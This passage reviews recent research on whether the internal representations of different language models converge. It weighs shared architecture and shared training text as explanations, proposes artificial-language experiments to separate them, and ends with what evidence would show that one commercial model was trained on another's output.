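There is some evidence for convergence in this weaker sense, but what it consists of is still an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that kept their trend differ from the rest in what they compare as well as in how local they are.

Other results suggest more ordinary reasons for the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports an average CKA of 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for networks with random parameters. The untrained networks had learned nothing, so their similarity must come from their shared design. CKA's sensitivity to width may also have raised both figures. Among the trained models, similarity was strongest in the layers that process the input and on hard problems where the models' reasoning failed.

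Shared training text is another possible reason. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares four models. Three grouped words on related topics in a similar way, but only one did so reliably for true synonyms that look different. Words on related topics often appear in the same texts, so the models may simply have learned the same patterns of word use.

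An experiment with artificial languages could separate these reasons. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) uses languages that share higher-level grammatical rules but differ in lower-level rules, somewhat as two human languages can describe the same events in different words. Researchers can train a separate model on each language, so that the models share no training text and neither has access to the other's output. Any similarity between the models beyond that between untrained networks would then have to come from the structure the languages share.

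An investigator who suspects that one commercial model learned from another needs evidence that it was trained on the other's output, as well as evidence that the two are similar. The second model must have trained after the first model's output became available, and its data or training method must have given it access to that output. The decisive test is to retrain the second model without that output.
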